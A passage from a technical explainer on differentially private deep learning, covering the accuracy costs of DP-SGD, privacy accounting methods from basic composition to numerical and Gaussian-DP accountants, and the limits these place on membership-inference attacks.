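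This calculation also shows why a large network is harder to train privately. Only the noise in one direction matters to the attacker, but DP-SGD adds noise in all of them. With 100 million parameters, the noise would be 76C long without improving anyone's privacy. Yet on the image dataset CIFAR-10, De and colleagues' 40-layer network beat their 16-layer one at every ε they tried from 2 to 8, and was only slightly worse at ε = 1. Many researchers had expected the extra noise to make large networks do badly under DP-SGD, but much of it probably lands in directions that hardly affect the network's predictions.

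### Large batches and pretrained models

With σ fixed, a batch ten times as large has a tenth of the noise in its average gradient, so a batch of 5,000 would reduce the noise to 0.76C. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the variance of the privacy noise falls with the square of the batch size, while the variance from sampling examples falls only in proportion to the batch size.

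But σ can't stay fixed if the larger batches come from the same 50,000 records. Each record would take part in ten times as many steps, so keeping ε at 1 over 10,000 steps would mean raising σ from 3.8 to about 37. The noise in the average would then be about 7.5C, hardly an improvement for ten times the computation. Going from a batch of 50 to one of 500 helps much more. It roughly halves the noise, because privacy deteriorates very quickly once σ falls below about 1, so σ can't be reduced in proportion to the batch size when batches are tiny.

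Large batches should therefore help most when σ would otherwise be low, either because the batches are very small or because ε is large. Consistent with this, De and colleagues found that at ε = 8, increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.3% to 70.0%. They also found that beyond a certain size, larger batches need more passes through the data. Mokhtari and colleagues kept the number of passes at 20 and raised the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096. This helped in 80% of their experiments on a large set of chest X-rays but not on a set of retinal images one-sixth the size. They think the smaller dataset left too few training steps.

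Using more data reduces the noise more reliably. With 500,000 records, the same sampling rate of 0.01 gives batches of 5,000, σ can stay at 3.8, and the noise falls to 0.76C. The developer should also choose a smaller δ, which requires slightly more noise.

Pretraining helps by reducing how much the network has to learn during the noisy steps. The developer first trains the network on public data without privacy, then uses DP-SGD only to adapt it to the private records. Tang, Panda and colleagues measured the effect in *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023), using artificial images that contain no real data and come from an untrained image generator. Starting from a network pretrained on these images improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7% without noise and by 12.5% with the noise needed for ε = 1. The pretrained and untrained networks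 then learned from the private data at about the same rate, so nearly all of the gain came from the better starting point.

A developer can also freeze most of a pretrained network and train only its last layer. If that layer has 10,000 parameters, the noise in the running example falls from 7.6C to 0.76C. Tang and colleagues reached 57.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way at ε = 0.1, about what De and colleagues got at ε = 1 by training a whole network from scratch. With larger privacy budgets, accuracy soon stops improving if only the last layer is trained, so Tang and colleagues use a small part of the budget to train that layer and the rest to train the whole network.

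### What ε = 1 costs

CIFAR-10 happens to match the running example. It has 50,000 training images, each showing one of ten kinds of object, and researchers usually report results at δ = 1e-5. De and colleagues published these accuracies in 2022:

| Training | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 56.8% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |

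The same kind of network gets more than 95% without privacy. From scratch, then, ε = 1 cost almost 40 percentage points. With pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, it cost very little. (Some researchers doubt that such public data is always free of privacy concerns.)

Much of the accuracy achieved when training from scratch came from adapting the training method to DP-SGD. Without these changes, the network classified only 50.8% of held-out images correctly at ε = 8. The largest gain came from group normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals separately for each image. Networks like this one normally use batch normalisation, which mixes information across the batch and so makes it impossible to limit one image's influence by clipping. Another large gain came from averaging the gradients of 16 randomly cropped or flipped copies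 of each image before clipping. Clipping still limits the copies' combined contribution to C, so using them doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

Later work has narrowed the gap. Tang and colleagues' full method reached 72.3% at ε = 1 without any real public images. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96%, but its method protects only the images, not their labels, so the guarantee is weaker than that of DP-SGD at the same ε. Some caution about new records is sensible. Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced the original results of 11 methods that their inventors had presented as the best available, but only 7 fully kept their advantage on other datasets or networks. The random noise also makes private training vary more from run to run, so one lucky result can be mistaken for a better method.

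Private training reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the best accuracy from private training from scratch was still only 39.2% in late 2025, at ε = 8, according to *DP-MicroAdam* (2025). De and colleagues reached 84.4% at ε = 1, but only by pretraining on an internal Google collection of four billion labelled images.

Medical images are a better test because they are closer to the data people want to protect. Mokhtari and colleagues pretrained a network on ImageNet, then trained it privately on 35,126 retinal images to grade damage from diabetes. Its AUROC was 0.84 without privacy, 0.79 at ε = 3 and 0.69 at ε = 1, so most of the loss came between ε = 3 and ε = 1. On the chest X-rays, the pretrained network scored about 0.785 at ε = 1, barely above the 0.782 of a network trained without public data. Pretraining on everyday photographs seems to help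 less when the private images look nothing like them, and the 94.7% on CIFAR-10 is probably a poor guide to what a hospital should expect.

In theory, the loss should grow quickly as ε shrinks. Halving ε requires roughly twice the σ, which quadruples the variance of the noise. Compagnoni and colleagues prove that, with all other settings fixed, the error remaining at the end of training grows in proportion to 1/ε² for DP-SGD, but to 1/ε for an optimiser that uses only the sign of each entry of the noisy gradient. Sign-based methods may therefore work better at small values of ε, at least for a developer who can't retune the learning rate for each ε.

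### Who loses accuracy, and which facts

Clipping doesn't affect all examples equally. In the batch of ten above, it let the other nine examples outweigh the one that differed. Examples from small groups often have long gradients, because the network has trained on few like them and predicts them badly, so clipping removes more of their influence. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* that adaptive clipping can make this worse. As the network learns the majority, most gradients shorten and C shrinks with them, so clipping cuts the minority's long gradients even more. They propose a lower limit for C.

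Language models can also lose factual accuracy in a way that the usual measures miss. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that were newer than the model's original training data. They gave the model the titles of these articles and asked it to write the text. A second language model split the output into individual claims and checked each against the real article.

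| Model | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Trained without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Trained at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Trained at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At ε = 8, the model wrote about the AI topics no more accurately than it had before seeing the articles. The differences are only a few points, and the automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about whether an article supported a claim. But the human judges found a larger gap. Among the better articles, they judged that the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of those from the model trained at ε = 16. The private model often did better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed this gap.

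Training a model privately from the start had a larger effect. VaultGemma, which Google trained entirely with DP-SGD at ε = 2, got 39.5% of its claims about the science topics right, compared with 50.4% for a similar non-private model.

These private models produced false statements about things they hadn't learned, rather than omitting them. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, which they think makes wrong words more likely.

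Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass (900 times in total). The test used only 30 facts, which made up 580 sentences per pass, and DP-SGD does much better with large datasets, so these thresholds probably don't carry over to a large training run. They did not train any model at ε = 1, which would have required more noise.

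## How many noisy steps add up to one epsilon

In the running example, training needs a noise multiplier of about 3.8 to reach ε = 1 at δ = 1e-5. A developer finds this number with a *privacy accountant*, a method or program that calculates the privacy guarantee from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T. Accountants can give very different values of ε for the same training run because many calculate only an upper bound, and some bounds are much looser than others.

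### From one step to many

Suppose at first that every step uses all 50,000 records, so q = 1. An attacker who sees a single step then faces the same problem as with one noisy count, so σ = 3.73 gives ε = 1 at δ = 1e-5.

More steps help the attacker because averaging reduces the noise. If the developer published the same count 10,000 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the results and make the noise √10,000 = 100 times smaller. In the worst case, T full-batch steps with noise multiplier σ therefore reveal exactly as much as one step with noise multiplier σ/√T. To keep ε at 1 over 10,000 full-batch steps, the developer needs σ = 373.

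The privacy loss gives the same result in a form that also works for other algorithms. The losses are logarithms of the ratios by which each step multiplies the attacker's odds, so they add up over the steps. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that the loss from one Gaussian step follows a bell curve with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. Over T steps, the mean grows in proportion to T but the standard deviation only in proportion to √T, because positive and negative losses partly cancel.

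Take a run of 10,000 full-batch steps with σ = 370, so that √T/σ = 0.27. Its total privacy loss has mean 0.036 and standard deviation 0.27. Writing μ for √T/σ and Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, the exact guarantee is

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

At δ = 1e-5 this gives ε = 1.01.

### Why adding up the epsilons fails

Few algorithms have such a convenient formula. The simplest general rule is *basic composition*, which adds up the ε's and the δ's of the steps. For the total δ to be 1e-5, each of the 10,000 steps can have a δ of only 1e-9. At that δ, one step with σ = 370 has an ε of about 0.0125, so 10,000 steps have a total ε of 125. That would let an attacker's odds rise by a factor with 55 digits, so the guarantee is worthless, even though the run satisfies ε = 1.01.

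Basic composition assumes that every step leaks as much as it can, always in the same direction. In Steinke's example with Laplace noise, which achieves pure differential privacy, the combined ratio reaches its maximum only if every noise draw is positive. With 100 draws, the chance of that is less than one in 10^30. Pure differential privacy has to cover even this outcome, so no rule that keeps δ at zero can improve on adding the epsilons in this example. A small positive δ lets us ignore the outcome.

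*Advanced composition*, which Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, takes advantage of this. If k steps each satisfy (ε, δ), the whole run has a δ of kδ + δ′, where the developer can choose δ′, and an ε of

ε√(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The first term grows only with √k because the losses partly cancel. The second covers the small average loss per step, which doesn't cancel. For the full-batch run, the total is about 8, which is far better than 125 but still allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 3,000.

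Most of the remaining overestimate comes from describing each step by a single pair (ε, δ). A Gaussian step satisfies a whole curve of such pairs, and *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) points out that any single pair gives a worse total than the curve would. A better theorem about pairs can't fix this, because the best possible one for identical steps is already known (Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues, *Connect the Dots*, 2022). For steps with different pairs, calculating the best total exactly is computationally intractable in general.

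### Records that miss most batches

At a sampling rate of 0.01, a record appears in only about 100 of the 10,000 steps, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. This uncertainty protects the record, an effect called *amplification by sampling*.

The proof is short. Consider some event at one step, and let a be its probability when the record is not in the batch and b its probability when it is. If the developer trains without the record, the probability is a. If the developer trains with it, the probability is (1 − q)a + qb. The step's own guarantee says that b is at most e^ε · a + δ, so

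(1 − q)a + qb ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · a + qδ

Sampling therefore reduces δ to qδ, and ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

With q = 0.01, sampling reduces a step's ε from 1 to 0.017. The benefit shrinks quickly for less private steps: an ε of 5 falls only to 0.91, and an ε of 8 to 3.4. Being left out of most batches protects a record less when its presence in a single batch is easy to detect.

The benefit also depends on how the developer samples. Steinke gives the example of including everyone with probability q and nobody otherwise. Each record still has probability q of taking part, but the other records reveal whether it did, so there is no meaningful amplification. The proof above assumes that each record enters the batch independently. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) develops a general method that also covers other sampling schemes. Many developers shuffle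 their data instead of sampling it, which needs a different analysis.

### A rule of thumb and where it breaks

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, combined noise, sampling and repetition in one result. Up to a constant factor, DP-SGD achieves

ε ≈ q√(T · ln(1/δ)) / σ

provided that ε is below some constant times q²T. For a fixed δ, the privacy of a run therefore depends mainly on q√T/σ. In the running example this is 0.01 × 100/3.8 = 0.26, almost the same as the 0.27 of the full-batch run, and ε is about 1 in both.

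The full-batch run needs a σ about 100 times as large, but it divides the noise by 100 times as many records. The noise in each entry of the average gradient is 0.0074C with full batches and 0.0076C with batches of 500. Sampling thus gives nearly the same privacy and noise with a hundredth of the computation.

By the same rule, training for four times as many steps at the same σ should double ε. For a run with q = 0.01 and σ = 4, Abadi and colleagues calculated that going from 100 passes through the data to 400 raised ε from 1.26 to 2.55.

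The rule underestimates ε when σ is small. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with a million records, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 1e-6. A full-batch run with the same q√T/σ would have an ε of about 0.27 after one pass through the data and 3.3 after 100 passes. The sampled run has an ε of 0.59 after one pass and 4.62 after 100. With so little noise, each step reveals a lot about the records in its batch, so sampling improves privacy less than the rule predicts. The rule is useful for planning, but a developer needs a privacy accountant to calculate the ε to report.

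### The moments accountant

Before 2016, the best way to account for DP-SGD's privacy loss was to find an (ε, δ) pair for one step, reduce it for sampling, and apply advanced composition. For the run with σ = 4 and 100 passes, Abadi and colleagues found that this gave ε = 9.34 at δ = 1e-5. Steinke explains that the result is so loose because the method allows for unusually large privacy losses twice, once when it summarizes each step as a pair and again when it combines the steps. Allowing for them once, at the end, would be enough.

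The *moments accountant* of Abadi and colleagues does this. Instead of a pair, it records how large the privacy loss L of each step tends to be, using the quantity

M(λ) = ln(average of e^(λL))

for a range of positive numbers λ. A larger λ gives more weight to rare, large losses. When the steps use independent noise, the averages multiply, so the values of M(λ) simply add up. This still works when each step depends on the results of earlier ones, as it does in training. At the end, the accountant uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average, to get

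δ = e^(M(λ) − λε)

Every λ gives a valid guarantee, so the accountant picks the one with the smallest δ.

For the full-batch run, M(λ) is λ(λ + 1) · T/(2σ²), or about 0.0365 · λ(λ + 1). With ε = 1.33 and λ = 17.8, M(λ) is 12.2 and λε is 23.7, so δ is about e^(12.2 − 23.7) = e^−11.5, or 1e-5. The moments accountant therefore proves ε = 1.33 for this run.

A sampled step is harder to analyse because the record may or may not be in the batch. If the record isn't in the dataset, the attacker sees a draw from a bell curve centred at 0. If it is, the curve is centred at 1 with probability q and at 0 otherwise. Abadi and colleagues calculated M(λ) from these two distributions by numerical integration. For the run that had ε = 9.34 under the earlier method, they got ε = 1.26.

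### Rényi and zero-concentrated differential privacy

Ilya Mironov turned the same idea into a definition in 2017, *Rényi differential privacy*. It describes an algorithm by a separate budget ε_α for each order α above 1, where α is λ + 1 and ε_α is M(λ)/λ. The budgets of the steps add up at each order. The usual conversion back to a pair is

ε = ε_α + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

Software tries many orders and reports the smallest ε. The second term is large at low orders and the first is large at high orders, so the best order is in between (18.8 for the full-batch run).

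*Zero-concentrated differential privacy* (zCDP) is a simpler version with a single number, ρ. It requires the budget at every order α to be at most ρα. A Gaussian step has ρ = 1/(2σ²), the ρ's add up over the steps, and the standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

The full-batch run has ρ = 0.0365, which gives ε = 1.33 again. zCDP is less suitable for sampled steps because the benefit of sampling fades at high orders, where the rare batches that contain the record dominate the average. As a result, no single small ρ works for every order.

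For the full-batch run, the standard conversion gives ε = 1.33, about a third higher than the exact value of 1.01. ρ describes Gaussian steps exactly, so all of the error comes from converting it to an (ε, δ) pair. About half of the error comes from treating every loss above ε as a complete failure, although the definition gives losses just above ε very little weight. This raises ε from 1.01 to 1.19, even if the probability of exceeding ε is calculated exactly. The rest comes from Markov's inequality, which overstates that probability and raises ε to 1.33. Steinke also gives a conversion that accounts for the weights, which lowers ε to 1.10.

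### Tracking the whole distribution

Newer accountants avoid these losses by calculating the distribution of the total privacy loss directly. They work in four steps:

1. Work out the distribution of the privacy loss for one step from σ and q.
2. Approximate it by a list of probabilities on a fine grid of possible losses.
3. Combine the list with itself T times to get the distribution of the total loss.
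4. For any ε, average the weights 1 − e^(ε − L) over all losses above ε. The result is δ.

The third step would be very slow if the program added up every combination of losses. The *fast Fourier transform* (FFT), a standard algorithm from signal processing, turns this calculation into a simple multiplication. Antti Koskela and colleagues introduced this method for privacy accounting in 2020. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) extends it to runs whose steps differ, for example because the developer changes σ during training. It also bounds the approximation error, so a developer can choose a grid fine enough for the accuracy required.

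The main difficulty is that small rounding errors can add up over thousands of steps. Gopi and colleagues shift the rounded losses so that their average matches the true average. The errors then tend to cancel, and the total error grows with √T rather than T. This allows a coarser grid, which makes the program much faster. At the same accuracy, they couldn't run an earlier program beyond 2,000 steps because it became unstable. Their own program calculates upper and lower bounds on ε that nearly coincide. When they tested it on full-batch training, which has an exact formula, the correct value fell between the bounds.

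Earlier programs rounded each loss up to the next grid point, which gives an upper bound that is valid but looser than necessary. Doroshenko and colleagues instead calculate δ exactly at selected values of e^ε and join the points with straight lines. Because the true curve is convex, these lines never fall below it, so the result is still a valid upper bound. They prove that no other upper bound on the same grid is tighter.

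Other methods don't use a grid. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (2021) keeps exact formulas for the steps and calculates numerically only to obtain ε or δ. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes a *saddle-point accountant*, which approximates the distribution after shifting its weight towards the rare, large losses that determine δ. A simpler approximation based on the central limit theorem, which leads to Gaussian differential privacy, can give an ε that is too low. This is worse than an ε that is too high, because it overstates the protection that the training provides.

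For ordinary DP-SGD, the problem of adding up privacy loss over many steps is largely solved. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, argue that one can treat the results of numerical accountants as exact, apart from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They cite experiments in which researchers attacked DP-SGD, using training data chosen to make the attack as easy as possible, and measured nearly as much leakage as the accountants allow. Accounting for other training schemes still needs work. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) covers one that uses each record in a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. In one of its examples, finding the noise for ε = 1 at δ = 1e-6 takes a few minutes at most, compared with several hours for an earlier method.

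### One run, several epsilons

The table compares the methods on two runs of 10,000 steps, both at δ = 1e-5. The sampled run corresponds to training on 50,000 records with batches of 500. Its values of 9.34 and 1.26 come from Abadi and colleagues.

| Method | ε, full batch, σ = 370 | ε, q = 0.01, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 125 | about 220 |
| Advanced composition | 8.0 | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant, standard conversion | 1.33 | 1.26 |
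| zCDP, tighter conversion | 1.10 | – |
| Exact formula or numerical accountant | 1.01 | about 0.95 |

Within each column, the training is identical. The developer could truthfully report any of the column's values for the same network, since each is a valid upper bound. But a reader who saw 9.34 in one paper and 0.95 in another would probably conclude that the second network was far more private.

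The choice of accountant may matter a lot for a short run but little for a long one with a fairly large ε. In Ponomareva and colleagues' example with a million records, Rényi accounting gives ε = 1.2 after one pass, about twice the 0.59 from an accountant that tracks the whole distribution. After 100 passes, the two give 4.95 and 4.62, a difference of 7%.

### What better accounting has changed

Part of the fall in reported epsilons since 2016 came from better accounting rather than better protection. Before comparing an old ε with a new one, a developer should recalculate the old one from σ, q, T and δ, which doesn't require retraining.

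Better accounting also lets developers train with less noise or for more steps. They usually fix ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps, then use the accountant to find the smallest σ that meets the target. Tang and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 with the accountant of Gopi and colleagues, rounding σ up to the next 0.1 to be safe. In the running example, the moments accountant with its standard conversion would require a σ of about 5 for ε = 1, but 3.8 is enough. The developer can therefore use about a quarter less noise, or keep σ at 5 and take about 70% more steps. Either way, the ε = 1 guarantee still holds, though the network reveals more than it would have with the unnecessary noise.

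Better accounting explains only a small part of the progress in accuracy. Abadi and colleagues, who already used the moments accountant, reached 67% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 with a network partly pretrained on a similar public dataset. Six years later, De and colleagues reached 95.4% at the same ε and δ. A quarter less noise can't explain most of that difference. Larger networks, better pretraining and training methods adapted to the noise probably contributed much more.

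## Gaussian differential privacy: one number for the whole curve

A numerical accountant calculates a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs for a training run, but developers usually report only one of them. A reader who knows only that pair has to assume the worst algorithm that satisfies it, which is usually much less private than the one the developer ran. *Gaussian differential privacy* (GDP) avoids most of this problem for DP-SGD. It describes a run with one number, μ, from which anyone can calculate a whole curve of pairs.

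### The trade-off curve

An attacker who guesses membership can label a non-member as a member (a false positive) or miss a member (a false negative). Labeling fewer people as members makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common. The *trade-off curve* f gives the lowest false negative rate any attacker can reach at each false positive rate α. The true positive rate is therefore at most 1 − f(α).

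If the model reveals nothing about a record, the attacker can only guess at random. An attacker who accuses 10% of people at random misses 90% of the members, so f(α) = 1 − α. Every other trade-off curve lies on or below this line, and a lower curve means less privacy.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, turned the curve into a definition. An algorithm is *f-differentially private* (f-DP) if its own trade-off curve never falls below f, whichever two neighbouring datasets the attacker has to tell apart. The usual definition is a special case, because satisfying a pair (ε, δ) is equivalent to satisfying f-DP with

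f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^−ε · (1 − δ − α)}

The two sloping lines in this formula are the limits that the definition of differential privacy places on true positives and true negatives. If an algorithm satisfies several (ε, δ) pairs, its curve has to stay above all of their lines. DP-SGD satisfies infinitely many pairs, and their lines together form a smooth curve that is mostly well above the lines of any single pair.

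The trade-off curve fully describes how well an attacker can tell two datasets apart. This follows from a theorem that David Blackwell proved around 1950. If algorithm A has a higher curve than algorithm B everywhere, someone with B's output could turn it into A's output without seeing the data, so no attack can work better against A than against B. Dong and colleagues show that comparing two algorithms' Rényi budgets doesn't always justify this conclusion.

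### Two bell curves

GDP uses the trade-off curve of a guessing game. Someone draws a number from one of two normal distributions, centred at 0 and μ, each with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker sees the number and guesses which distribution it came from. A training run is μ-GDP if finding out whether a record was in the training data is at least as hard as this game.

The attacker's best strategy is to choose a threshold and say "the record was there" whenever the number is above it. In *A Unified Interpretation of the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Kaissis, Knolle and colleagues (2022) draw the threshold as a vertical line through the two overlapping curves. The false positive rate is the area under the left curve to the right of the line, and the false negative rate is the area under the right curve to the left of the line. Moving the line to the right lowers the false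 positive rate and raises the false negative rate.

For a false positive rate of α, the attacker puts the line at Φ⁻¹(1 − α), the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability 1 − α. The right curve has its centre at μ, so the false negative rate is

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

If μ is 0, the two bell curves coincide and the formula gives 1 − α. At μ = 0.268, the curves share 89% of their area, and a guess based on the best threshold, halfway between the centres, is right 55.3% of the time. At μ = 3, such a guess is right 93% of the time.

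An attacker who sees a number with Gaussian noise is playing exactly this game. If one record can change a count by at most 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, then μ = 1/σ. Kaissis and colleagues describe μ as a signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the largest possible effect of one record. The noisy count that satisfies ε = 1 at δ = 1e-5 has σ = 3.73, so its μ is 0.268.

### Combining steps and converting to epsilon

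If several steps on the same data are μ₁-GDP, μ₂-GDP and so on, the whole sequence is μ-GDP with

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T²)

This is Pythagoras's theorem. Each step adds a dimension in which the centres of the two bell curves are μᵢ apart, and how well an attacker can distinguish the curves depends only on the straight-line distance between their centres. A full-batch step with σ = 373 has a μ of 0.00268, and 10,000 such steps together have a μ of 0.268.

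The rule also applies to whole training runs. If a developer trains two networks on the same 50,000 records, each with μ = 0.268, the two together have a μ of 0.379. That corresponds to ε = 1.47 at δ = 1e-5, whereas adding the two (ε, δ) pairs would give ε = 2 at δ = 2e-5. For a group of k records, a guarantee of μ becomes kμ, so a group of ten has a μ of 2.68 when each record has 0.268.

The conversion from μ to ε uses the same formula as the exact guarantee for full-batch training:

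δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

Dong and colleagues show that an algorithm is μ-GDP if and only if it satisfies every pair (ε, δ) that this formula produces for ε ≥ 0. For μ = 0.268, those pairs include (1, 1e-5), (1.3, 1e-7) and (0, 0.107). An algorithm that satisfies only one of them is not necessarily 0.268-GDP.

### A formula for DP-SGD

The composition rule doesn't directly apply to steps that sample their batches, because a sampled step with Gaussian noise isn't exactly GDP. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) proves this with a dataset of one record that has a 50% chance of entering the batch. When the record is left out, the output is just noise, as if the dataset were empty, so no output can reduce the attacker's odds that the record is there by more than half. In the game with two bell curves, a low enough number can reduce those odds by any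 factor.

The difference largely disappears over many steps. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for trade-off curves. If a run has many steps that each reveal little, and no single step dominates, its trade-off curve approaches that of GDP. This happens because the privacy losses add up, and a sum of many small random quantities tends towards a bell curve. The approximation can be good even for ten steps. If each satisfies ε = 0.316 with δ = 0, their combined curve differs from that of μ = 1 by less than 0.013 at every point. The best single (ε, δ) pair at δ = 0.001 has ε = 2.89 and describes the same ten steps much less accurately.

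Zhiqi Bu, Jinshuo Dong, Qi Long and Weijie Su applied this idea to DP-SGD in 2019. For a sampling rate q, noise multiplier σ and T steps, the central limit formula is

μ ≈ q√(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

To derive the formula, let r be the ratio by which one step would multiply the attacker's odds if the record were certain to be in the batch. The record is in the batch only with probability q, so the actual ratio is 1 + q(r − 1), and its logarithm, the privacy loss, is about q(r − 1). If the record isn't in the dataset, r has a variance of e^(1/σ²) − 1, so the total loss over T steps has a variance of about q²T(e^(1/σ²) − 1). In the game with two bell curves, the privacy loss has standard deviation μ, so the square root of this variance gives the formula for μ.

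In the running example, with 50,000 records, batches of 500 and 10,000 steps, q√T is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the formula simplifies to μ ≈ √(e^(1/σ²) − 1). Reaching μ = 0.268 requires σ = 3.8, the same noise multiplier that a numerical accountant gives for ε = 1 at δ = 1e-5. When σ is large, the formula is close to q√T/σ, the quantity in Abadi and colleagues' rule of thumb.

### Why the formula can understate the loss

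The central limit formula becomes exact only as the number of steps goes to infinity, and for a real run it can give a μ that is too small. For a run with q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8, Gopi and colleagues found that an accountant based on this formula can give an ε significantly below the true value.

The central limit theorem describes the middle of a distribution well, but δ depends on rare, large privacy losses in the tail. When σ is small, a single step can produce a very large loss. Suppose the record is in the batch in the run Gopi and colleagues tested, and the noise pushes the result a further three standard deviations in the revealing direction. The loss from this step is 0.088, about 45 times the standard deviation of the loss from one step. A few such steps give the total a longer tail than a bell curve has. In the running example, where σ = 3.8, the same event produces a loss of 0.013,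 less than five times the standard deviation of the loss from one step.

The central limit formula can substantially underestimate ε in short runs. In the million-record example of Ponomareva and colleagues, it gives ε = 0.37 after one pass through the data, while an accountant that tracks the whole distribution gives 0.59. After 100 passes the values are relatively closer, at 4.48 and 4.62.

Dong and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem that bounds the error. With 10,000 steps, the bound is at least 0.0056 for each error rate. This is hundreds of times larger than a δ of 1e-5, so the theorem can't certify such a small δ.

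### 73% or 55%

If members and non-members are equally common, epsilon = 1 and delta = 1e-5 alone limit the accuracy of membership guesses to 73.1%. If the run's trade-off curve is also like that of Gaussian noise, μ is about 0.27 and the limit drops to 55.3%.

Both figures are correct. The limit for the pair (1, 1e-5) has to hold for every mechanism that satisfies it, including randomised response, which reaches 73.1%. A 0.268-GDP run also satisfies the pair (0, 0.107), for which the general accuracy limit, (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1), is 55.3%. A δ of 0.107 would be unacceptable if it were the chance of publishing someone's record, but here it is another point on the privacy curve of Gaussian noise.

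The gap depends on how many false positives the attacker accepts:

| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate, pair (1, 1e-5) alone | Highest true positive rate, μ = 0.268 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 15.5% |
| 1% | 2.72% | 1.98% |
| 0.1% | 0.273% | 0.238% |
| 0.0055% | 0.016% | 0.016% |
| 0.00001% (1e-7) | 0.00103% | 0.00004% |

At a false positive rate of 10%, the pair alone permits nearly twice as many correct accusations as μ does. The two limits move closer together as false positives become rarer, and they meet at a rate of about 1 in 18,000, where the right bell curve is exactly e times as high as the left one at the attacker's threshold. Below that rate they separate again, and at 1 in 10 million the pair permits 25 times as many correct accusations as μ does. Almost all of these come from δ, because the pair alone would allow the algorithm to publish a record outright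 with probability 1e-5.

The two limits touch but don't cross, because a 0.268-GDP run also satisfies the pair, so its limit can't be higher than the pair's. The Gaussian limit does cross the simpler line on which the true positive rate is e times the false positive rate, at a false positive rate of about 0.015%. Below that rate, an attacker can do better than ε = 1 would allow without the δ. For instance, at a false positive rate of 1 in 10 million, the true positive rate can be about four times the false positive rate.

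An attacker who makes only a few accusations can therefore be more confident about them than the 55% suggests. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* calculates this for μ = 0.25, again with equal numbers of members and non-members. An attacker who catches only 1% of the members can be right in up to 66.7% of accusations. One who catches only 1 in 100,000 can be right in up to 75.9%, which is more than the 73.1% that ε = 1 permits when δ is zero. These accusations are very rare, so they hardly affect the average accuracy.

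At larger values of ε, the pair alone is a much worse description. The table uses the conversions from ε to μ by Gomez and colleagues, at δ = 1e-5:

| ε | μ | Highest accuracy, pair alone | Highest accuracy, μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 73.1% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 88.1% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 98.2% | 68% |
| 6 | 1.31 | 99.75% | 74% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 80% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 99.995% | 84% |

Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* compares two bounds, at ε = 2, on the error rates of an attacker who makes both kinds of mistake equally often. The (ε, δ) pair alone allows error rates as low as about 12%, but the full curve of the same noisy algorithm shows that they can't be below about 40%.

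A run with ε = 8 still isn't very private, although it looks much safer in the last column of the table than it does from the (ε, δ) pair. Its μ is 1.67, so an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% could identify up to 7.8% of the members, 78 times as many as by random guessing. For ε = 1, the same attacker could identify at most 0.24%.

### Epsilons at different deltas

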